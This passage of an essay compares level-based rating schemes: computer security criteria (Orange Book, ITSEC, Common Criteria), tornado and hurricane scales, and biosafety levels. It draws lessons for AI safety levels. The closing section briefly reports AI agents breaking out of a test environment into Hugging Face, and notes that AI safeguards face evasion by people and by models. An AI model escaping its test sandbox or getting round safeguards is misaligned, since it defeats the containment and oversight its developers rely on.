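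Even the lower classes were hard to apply. An early draft named RACF, an IBM security product, as an example of C2, but evaluators gave it C1 in 1984. Lipner remembers that it did not clear old data before reusing space, while Schaefer remembers that customers could turn off its logs. Evaluators and manufacturers posted more than 2,500 forum entries about what the criteria meant. Official interpretations could take years and always seemed to add requirements, which Schaefer calls "criteria creep". Earning a C2 rating may therefore have required more in the 1990s than in 1985, though the text had not changed. Unlike SAE's clarifications of its driving levels, each clarification of the Orange Book could require months of work from a manufacturer.

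### Windows NT at C2

Microsoft agreed in 1992 to an evaluation of its Windows NT operating system, and the centre listed version 3.5 at C2 in June 1995. Microsoft's *C2 Security Overview* explains that the rating covered Windows NT only as a stand-alone system and that its networking was still being evaluated. Microsoft sold the server version as a "Network Operating System", and nearly every buyer would connect it to a network, a use the rating did not cover. Microsoft had also left some components out of the evaluation to save time, according to its *C2 evaluation and certification for Windows NT*.

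In December 1999, Windows NT 4.0 received a C2 rating that included networking, as Microsoft announced in *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999). By then, version 4.0 had been on sale for more than three years, and Windows 2000 replaced it less than three months later.

Microsoft called C2 the highest rating that a general-purpose operating system could achieve, although Multics, also a general-purpose system, had reached B2. Microsoft also advertised that some parts of Windows NT met B2 requirements, much as carmakers later advertised "Level 2+" systems. The C2 rating was useful to buyers because evaluators had checked the logins, file permissions and logs, but it was much weaker evidence that Windows NT could withstand an attack over the internet.

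### Europe's two-part ratings

France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom agreed on their own criteria, ITSEC, which appeared in the British Department of Trade and Industry's *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (1991). ITSEC defines security as protection against unauthorised changes and loss of service as well as disclosure. It grades assurance from E1 to E6 and describes protections separately, in a maker's own words or by reference to standard classes. Five of the ten sample classes correspond to the Orange Book, and the others cover needs such as keeping a system available or protecting data sent between computers.

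The two schemes correspond roughly like this:

| Orange Book | ITSEC protections | ITSEC assurance |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | F-C1 | E1 |
| C2 | F-C2 | E2 |
| B1 | F-B1 | E3 |
| B2 | F-B2 | E4 |
| B3 | F-B3 | E5 |
| A1 | F-B3 | E6 |

B3 and A1 share a class of protections because A1 adds only assurance. A system like KVM/370 could have received a high E grade for what it did well, along with a plain statement of the protections it lacked.

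British evaluators rated Windows NT 4.0 at E3/F-C2, which combines the protections of C2 with roughly the assurance of B1. The Orange Book had no class for this combination, so the system could only be rated C2 under it. The two-part rating gives more information, but only to people who read both parts. Microsoft's *ITSEC Rating Confirms Security of Windows NT 4.0* (1999) presented it as proof of a "robust security architecture" and as the highest rating such a system could get.

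### The Common Criteria

Manufacturers who sold in both America and Europe had to go through two evaluations, so officials from the United States, Canada and Europe merged their criteria. The result, the Common Criteria, became an international standard in 1999 and kept ITSEC's separation of protections from assurance.

Assurance has seven levels, from EAL1, which requires basic testing of the product's functions, to EAL7, which requires formal verification of its design. Protections are set out in two kinds of document:

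- A protection profile gives the requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls. The American draft in NIST and NSA's *Federal Criteria for Information Technology Security* (1992) had already devoted a volume to developing such profiles.
- A security target describes what one particular product does, the setting it is meant for and the assurance level its maker wants. It can claim to meet a profile.

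According to GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), an assurance level indicates how much analysis and testing evaluators did. It doesn't measure how ambitious the product's security goals were. Windows 2000 reached EAL4 in 2002 under a C2-based profile that covered only "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. Evaluators had checked fairly thoroughly that the system met a modest goal. A buyer who saw only "EAL4" could easily think the system would stop a determined attacker.

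### Slow evaluations and misread levels

The Common Criteria soon had some of the Orange Book's problems. Laboratories told GAO that manufacturers took about six months on average to complete the documents before testing could begin. Of 18 US agencies that had bought evaluated products, 10 said the products on the list of evaluated products were not the latest versions, and 7 said the list lacked products they needed. A manager at the network equipment maker Cisco said products could be obsolete by the time they were approved, according to FCW's *GAO* (2006).

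A certificate applies to one version of a product. Makers could save time by asking evaluators to check only the changes in the next version, but they had to ask again for each new version. Makers could also withdraw a feature from the evaluation if evaluators found a flaw in it. The certificate would then be accurate about the remaining features, but customers might still use the flawed one.

A place on the list meant that a product had met its maker's claims, but US officials warned that this "does not by itself mean that it is secure". GAO also found that nobody had measured whether evaluations improved security. Laboratories knew which flaws they had found and which manufacturers had fixed, but confidentiality agreements had kept the US scheme from collecting this data.

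Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) reported that Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, thought evaluation had some benefit but was "not cost-effective". Lipner writes that when researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, evaluated products did no better under attack than others. He is not neutral, because he created Microsoft's process for developing secure software, an alternative to this kind of evaluation. But the governments running the scheme came to a similar conclusion about its detailed examinations.

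### From assurance levels to product profiles

The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the US scheme, once planned to deal with budget cuts by concentrating on medium- and high-assurance evaluations, according to its slides. It later did nearly the reverse, moving to profiles that specify a product's security features narrowly and list the tests for them. In March 2014 it stated that broad evaluations of operating systems, the kind the Orange Book had been written for, did not improve security enough to justify their cost. NSA (2023) describes American evaluations as checks against "technology-specific security requirements".

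Under the international agreement, member countries used to accept one another's certificates up to EAL4. Since September 2014, they have had to accept certificates based on profiles that several countries developed together, but other certificates only up to EAL2. A manufacturer can still get an EAL4 certificate, but other members don't have to recognise the work beyond EAL2. The levels kept their definitions but lost much of their practical effect, as Anthropic's commitments did when the company dropped its promise to pause.

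The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria still contains all seven levels, now in a separate part for packages of requirements. The European Union's certification scheme, EUCC, which has applied since February 2025, uses the Common Criteria and issues certificates at two levels, "substantial" and "high". The level depends on how thoroughly evaluators search for weaknesses and how capable an attacker they assume. This is closer to what buyers want to know than the amount of documentation is. But buyers can mistake "high" for "secure" even more easily than "EAL4", and they still have to check which protections the certificate covers.

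### The case for common ratings

NIST (2000) said the US scheme was meant to help buyers choose products and manufacturers sell them worldwide, and there is decent evidence that it did both. By February 2006, one evaluation was enough to sell a product in 22 countries, and by 2023 the arrangement had 31 members. Agencies, manufacturers and laboratories in all the member countries could use the same terms for what a product claimed and how closely it had been checked.

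The ratings also created a market for evaluation. The Orange Book's evaluators had worked for the government and charged nothing, but by 2006 ten accredited commercial laboratories were competing for American work. The number of products with US certificates rose from about 20 in January 2002 to 127 four years later. Much of the demand was compulsory, because from July 2002 agencies generally had to buy evaluated products for national security systems.

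Many participants thought the evaluations were worthwhile. In GAO's survey, 15 of the 18 agencies reported some benefit, and 11 said the ratings had helped them decide what to buy. Six of the seven manufacturers GAO visited said evaluation had improved how they developed software. Officials estimated that an average evaluation led to two or three fixes. These are opinions and estimates from people involved in the scheme, but fixing a flaw improves a product even if others remain.

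The Orange Book may have had a lasting effect too. Most large manufacturers sought C2 for their operating systems, and individual logins, file permissions and logs are now normal. Lipner leaves open whether manufacturers would have added these features anyway.

### More flexibility, harder comparisons

Separating protections from assurance made the scheme easier to extend. When a new kind of product appears, officials can write a profile for it without changing what EAL2 means or regrading older products. Under the Orange Book, they had to interpret rules written for shared mainframes or add a class. One agency asked for a new class, C3, to suit its own policies.

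Schaefer still prefers the seven fixed classes. He argues that even experts find it very hard to compare a huge number of profiles that differ slightly in their rules or assurance. Schell had the same worry about procurement officers, and the Common Criteria did not remove it. Two firewalls rated EAL2 may have been evaluated against different claims, so a buyer has to read both security targets to know which firewall offers more.

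Standard profiles partly answer this objection. If every firewall maker has to meet the same profile, buyers can again compare products by a single pass or fail. *Musings on a Book of Orange* describes this as a return to bundling and suggests that splitting up the old classes lost some of the thought behind combining their requirements. Each new bundle covers only one type of product, so officials can replace the firewall profile without reopening the one for operating systems. They still have to update each profile as attacks change, and a product that passes every test may still have a flaw that the tests don't cover.

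## Hazard scales and biosafety levels

The US government stopped rating computers by the Orange Book after less than twenty years, but some level schemes in other fields have lasted more than twice as long. American surveyors have rated tornadoes from 0 to 5 and forecasters have rated hurricanes from 1 to 5 since the 1970s, and American laboratories have used four biosafety levels since 1984. Their maintainers have changed all of these schemes, sometimes with unintended effects.

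### Fujita's tornado scale

Tornadoes seldom pass over measuring instruments, so surveyors estimate their wind speeds from the damage. In 1971 Ted Fujita, a meteorologist at the University of Chicago, published a scale that linked types of damage to wind speeds. Class F began at 6.302 × (F + 2)^1.5 metres per second. That put the start of F1 at 73 mph, where the Beaufort scale used by sailors ends, and the start of F12 at the speed of sound. Fujita used only F0 to F5 because he thought damage from faster winds would look the same as F5 damage.

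The formula gave neat steps but had little to do with how buildings fail. *Where Have the EF5s Gone?* (Lyza, Brooks and Krocak) describes a 1998 tornado in Alabama that was rated F5. Engineers could explain its damage with winds of 114–150 mph, well below the 261 mph at which Fujita's F5 started. Surveyors also had trouble allowing for bad construction. They raised the rating of a 2002 tornado in La Plata, Maryland, from F4 to F5, then lowered it again after a structural engineer found that many of the worst-hit homes had been poorly attached to their foundations, or not attached at all.

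### The same house on two scales

In 2001 a group of the scale's users met to discuss a replacement, and insisted on preserving the historical records. Texas Tech University's *A Recommendation for an Enhanced Fujita Scale (EF-Scale)* (2006) explains how its engineers tried to do this:

1. They listed 28 damage indicators, including types of building, towers and trees, and described several degrees of damage for each.
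2. Six experts estimated the wind speed needed for each degree of damage. They saw the group's results and revised their estimates over three rounds.
3. Six National Weather Service staff rated the same degrees of damage on Fujita's scale.
4. The engineers fitted a line to the two sets of answers: new speed = 0.6246 × old speed + 36.4 mph.

The line converts each old boundary into a new one. For example, F5 began at a three-second gust of 262 mph, so EF5 begins at 0.6246 × 262 + 36.4 = 200 mph. An old F3 therefore becomes an EF3 with a lower wind speed, without a new damage survey. The National Weather Service adopted the new scale in February 2007.

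Suppose a tornado knocks down every wall of a well-built house but leaves the rubble on the concrete slab, while a second tornado sweeps an identical house off its slab altogether:

| Damage | Fujita scale | Enhanced Fujita scale |
|---|---|---|
| All walls down | F4, 210–261 mph | EF4, about 170 mph |
| Slab swept clean | F5, 262–317 mph | EF4, about 200 mph |

The first tornado keeps its class while its estimated wind speed falls by at least 40 mph, as the engineers intended. The second drops a class because the engineers rounded the boundaries to multiples of five and defined EF5 as "over 200". Before rounding, the fitted line put the start of EF5 at exactly 200 mph, so the clean slab would just have qualified. A surveyor can still adjust the estimate for a clean slab to anywhere from 165 to 220 mph, depending on how well the house was built, and so can rate the same slab EF3, EF4 or EF5.

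### Twelve years without an EF5

After an EF5 tornado, the top class, struck Moore, Oklahoma, on 20 May 2013, the United States did not have another until one struck near Enderlin, North Dakota, on 20 June 2025. Lyza and colleagues calculated how unlikely such a gap was. At least one tornado in the top class occurred in 59 of the 134 years from 1880 to 2013, so the chance of a year without one was 56%. If the years are independent, the chance of ten such years in a row is 0.56¹⁰, or about 0.3%.

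They think surveyors became stricter. In the scale's first years, surveyors gave EF5 ratings on evidence that would probably not be enough now. The 2011 tornado in Hackleburg, Alabama, swept away dozens of homes, but the survey explicitly noted only one as anchored to its foundation. Surveyors based the EF5 rating partly on cars thrown 150–200 yards. If all the EF4 tornadoes with estimated winds of 190–200 mph counted as EF5, EF5 tornadoes would occur in about as many years as they used to.

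That is good evidence that the standard changed, but it doesn't establish which standard is right. The La Plata case suggests that surveyors sometimes rated tornadoes too high under the old scale, and the old records contain no F5 tornadoes from 2001 to 2006, before the new scale came in. The proposed correction could also overshoot. Under Fujita's scale, surveyors put 0.16% of tornadoes rated 1 or higher in the top class. With the reclassified EF4s, the figure for 2007–2022 would be 0.27%, or 0.17% without one very large outbreak in April 2011. Lyza and colleagues also cite radar evidence that the new scale underestimates the winds in strong tornadoes.

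Surveyors first rated the Enderlin tornado EF3 and raised the rating to EF5 after months of analysis, according to Prairie Public's *Enderlin tornado rating upgraded to EF5* (2025). Engineers had worked out the wind speed from railway wagons that the tornado tipped over and threw, using a new technique from Western University in Canada. Railway wagons are not among the scale's 28 damage indicators. Only four of the indicators have any degree of damage with an expected speed above 200 mph: large shopping malls, institutional buildings such as hospitals, and two kinds of taller building. Such buildings are rare on the North Dakota prairie, so without the wagons the tornado would probably have kept a lower rating.

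The lower classes shifted too. Edwards, Brooks and Cohn (2021), in *Changes in Tornado Climatology Accompanying the Enhanced Fujita Scale*, compared the last twelve years of the old scale with the first twelve of the new one. The share of tornadoes in the lowest class fell from about 64% to 55%, while the share in class 1 rose from 26% to 33%. The recorded width of tornado paths also jumped as soon as surveyors started using the new scale, although the scale doesn't grade width. Although the engineers had kept the class names and a formula for converting between the scales, researchers who compare tornado counts from before and after 2007 still have to allow for the change.

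### Why hurricane categories lost storm surge

Herbert Saffir, an engineer, and Robert Simpson, director of the National Hurricane Center, devised their hurricane scale in the early 1970s. Each category had a range for wind speed, central pressure and storm surge, which is how far the storm raises the sea above its normal level. Pressure served mainly as a substitute for wind. Michael Brennan, a forecaster quoted in Soundings' *The new hurricane scale doesn’t take storm surge into account*, explains that aircraft could not then measure hurricane winds as they do now.

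The three columns often disagreed. These storms all had one category by wind and another by surge, using the old ranges in Northern Vermont University's *The Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Damage Potential Scale*:

| Storm | Category by wind | Peak surge | Category by surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charley, 2004 | 4 | 6–8 feet | 2 |
| Katrina, 2005 | 3 | About 28 feet | 5 |
| Ike, 2008 | 2 | 15–20 feet | 4 or 5 |

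Surge depends on wind, but also on the storm's size and path, the depth of the water near the shore and the shape of the coast. Ike was very large, and its surge in Texas was more than twice as high as the 6–8 feet the old table listed for Category 2.

The National Weather Service removed storm surge from the hurricane scale in 2010. Pressure had been removed about a decade earlier, according to Claims Journal's *Hurricane Scale No Longer Has Storm Surge, Inland Flooding Estimates* (2010). Past hurricanes kept their categories because forecasters had relied on wind when wind, pressure and surge indicated different categories. In 2012 the hurricane center moved some boundaries by 1 mph to make unit conversions cleaner. Again no storm changed category, because forecasters estimate hurricane winds in steps of five knots and none of those steps lay between the old and new boundaries. A 1 mph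 change had mattered for tornadoes because it fell exactly at the wind speed estimated for a house swept off its slab.

A hurricane's category now has a clear meaning, wind speed, but it leaves out the hazards that cause most deaths. Storm surge causes 49% of deaths in US hurricanes, rain 27% and wind 8%, according to figures cited in *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system*. The US National Hurricane Center has issued separate storm surge warnings since 2017, but many people still treat the category as a measure of overall danger.

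Some researchers want to recombine the hazards. WBRZ's *Category 6 possible in proposed new hurricane scale that considers all hazards* (2026) reports on a study suggesting that a combined scale for wind, surge and rain helps people understand the risks and decide whether to evacuate. A single number may well be better for a family making that decision, but an engineer designing a roof would still need to know the wind speed.

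### The case for a Category 6

Category 5 on the hurricane scale begins at 157 mph and has no upper limit. *The growing inadequacy of an open-ended Saffir–Simpson hurricane wind scale* (Wehner and Kossin, 2024) considered adding a Category 6 for winds above 192 mph, because climate change is making the strongest storms stronger. Five storms had passed that speed, all after 2010, according to Scientific American. One of them, Hurricane Patricia, reached 215 mph.

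Simpson himself had opposed a higher category, arguing that damage saturates because winds above 155 mph will rupture a building within seconds however well it is designed. *Cat 6 hurricanes have arrived*, a commentary in favour of the new category, replies that this may once have been true, but that builders in places such as southern Florida have since put up stronger buildings. It adds that the strongest hurricanes have gained about 12% in wind speed for each degree of ocean warming. Destructive power rises with roughly the cube of wind speed, so a 12% gain in speed means about 40% more destructive power (1.12³ ≈ 1.4).

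The tornado research partly supports Simpson on ordinary houses. Sustained winds of 157 mph usually bring gusts above 170 mph, the speed at which Texas Tech's experts expected every wall of a well-built house to collapse. A Category 6 would therefore be more informative about damage to hospitals and reinforced towers than about damage to most homes.

The hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy, the former federal emergency chief Craig Fugate and the atmospheric scientist Kristen Corbosiero told the Associated Press (2024) that they saw no need for a sixth category, though Corbosiero might reconsider if such a storm formed in the Gulf. People on a low-lying coast should already leave for a Category 5, and often for much weaker storms because of the surge. Kossin said the paper was meant to raise awareness and did not propose changing the scale, according to Berkeley Lab's *In a warming world, climate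 scientists consider category 6 hurricanes* (2024). He also accepted that adding a category would still leave water hazards out of the scale.

Adding a Category 6 to the hurricane scale would be easy because meteorologists keep each storm's wind speed as well as its category. They could use those speeds to reclassify every hurricane on record, and Categories 1 to 4 would stay the same.

### Biosafety levels grade the laboratory

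The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health published the first edition of *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* in 1984 and the sixth in 2020. Its four biosafety levels (BSLs) are sets of precautions:

| Level | Typical work | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill | Good basic practice, on an open bench |
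| BSL-2 | Microbes of moderate danger, such as *Salmonella* | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that may splash or create a mist |
| BSL-3 | Microbes that can kill if inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | Two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inward, and cabinets for all open work |
| BSL-4 | Often fatal microbes with no reliable treatment, such as Ebola virus | Air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets, in an isolated area |

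A separate scale sorts organisms into four risk groups, based on how serious a disease they cause and whether doctors can prevent or treat it. A laboratory's biosafety level can differ from the organism's risk group because staff consider first the organism and then the procedure, including how much material they will handle and whether it could become airborne. They choose a level and any extra precautions, have a biosafety specialist or committee review the plan, and check that the people and equipment can carry it out safely.

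The biosafety level required for work with the virus that causes COVID-19 depended on the procedure. American guidance allowed laboratories to run routine tests on patients' swabs at BSL-2 but called for BSL-3 to grow the virus, because a culture contains far more virus than a swab does.

This arrangement has made it easy to keep the same four levels. When a new virus appears, officials can recommend a level for each kind of work without redefining any of them. The sixth edition added appendices on subjects such as inactivating microbes and working at large scale, but kept the four levels. Still, the levels don't fit every laboratory. Many laboratories describe themselves as "BSL-2+", usually meaning a BSL-2 room in which staff follow some BSL-3 practices. The manual doesn't define this level, and SAE likewise doesn't define a Level 2+.

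### Why the World Health Organization moved away from levels

The World Health Organization (WHO) used the same four levels in earlier editions of its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, but stopped organising its advice around them in the fourth edition, published in 2020. It explained that people had come to believe an organism's risk group directly determined the laboratory's biosafety level. Staff who believe this may skip the risk assessment and take too few precautions with a dangerous procedure or too many with a safe one.

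Excessive precautions are a serious problem in poor countries. A hospital that thinks it needs a BSL-3 laboratory to test for tuberculosis may spend its money on ventilation it can't maintain, or not test at all. WHO also stressed that most laboratory accidents are caused by human error and poor training, which a more elaborate building does little to fix.

The 2020 manual sets core requirements for every laboratory, which WHO expects to be enough for most work. If the assessment finds a higher risk, the laboratory adds "heightened control measures" suited to that risk. One laboratory might add only a safety cabinet and respirators, while another also needs inward airflow. The most dangerous work requires maximum containment measures, which resemble BSL-4.

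So WHO kept an ordered scale with a fixed bottom and top, but let laboratories choose from a set of measures in the middle. This suits a laboratory with competent staff and a limited budget, but an inspector or a foreign partner can no longer tell from a label what equipment a laboratory has. Roger Schell had defended the Orange Book's fixed classes for much the same reason.

The four biosafety levels are still in use despite WHO's change. Many countries have written them into their regulations, architects design laboratories to meet them, and WHO's guidance on COVID-19 still used "BSL-2" and "BSL-3" as shorthand, so their continued use is only partly evidence that they work well. The American manual has always required the separate judgement about the work that WHO now emphasises, but people still confused the risk classification of organisms with biosafety levels.

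### How far this applies to AI

Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels but dropped the planned higher levels after 29 months. Apart from competition between companies, much of the reason is probably how fast AI changes.

A 170 mph wind does the same damage to the same house in 2026 as it did in 1971, so work on the Enhanced Fujita scale did not become obsolete during the roughly six years between the first meeting of users and official use. A similar revision for AI that finished in December 2026 would have started in 2020, the year GPT-3 was released, and most of its examples would have described systems that nobody uses any more.

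Tornado researchers also have far more cases to learn from than AI developers do. Surveyors rated more than 17,000 tornadoes at F1 or above between 1973 and early 2007, so the experts who matched damage to wind speed had seen many examples of both. Nobody has a comparable set of cases linking AI models' test scores to later help with biological weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore had to set their thresholds largely by argument, and they have no formula like Texas Tech's for converting old thresholds into new ones.

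A hurricane's category has no effect on the storm, but an AI developer may look for ways to avoid a level whose requirements are expensive to meet.

AI capability levels share a weakness with the tornado scale in that both can give a low rating for lack of evidence. A violent tornado that crosses empty fields leaves little damage to survey, and for decades surveyors gave such tornadoes the lowest rating by default. Since 2016 they have been able to record the rating as unknown. A model can likewise get a low rating because testers never gave it a task that would reveal what it can do. The mistake is more dangerous with AI because a model is rated shortly before it goes on sale, while a tornado is rated after it has ended.

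Biosafety is the closest of the three to AI, because people choose both the work and the precautions. Its separation of organism, procedure and laboratory corresponds well to separating a model's capability, use and safeguards. But laboratory precautions stay effective for a long time. Inward airflow that contains tuberculosis bacteria today will still contain them in ten years. AI safeguards have to withstand people who keep inventing new ways round them, and increasingly the models themselves, as OpenAI found when its agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face. A level defined by a fixed list of AI safeguards could therefore become too weak even if the model it was written for never changed.
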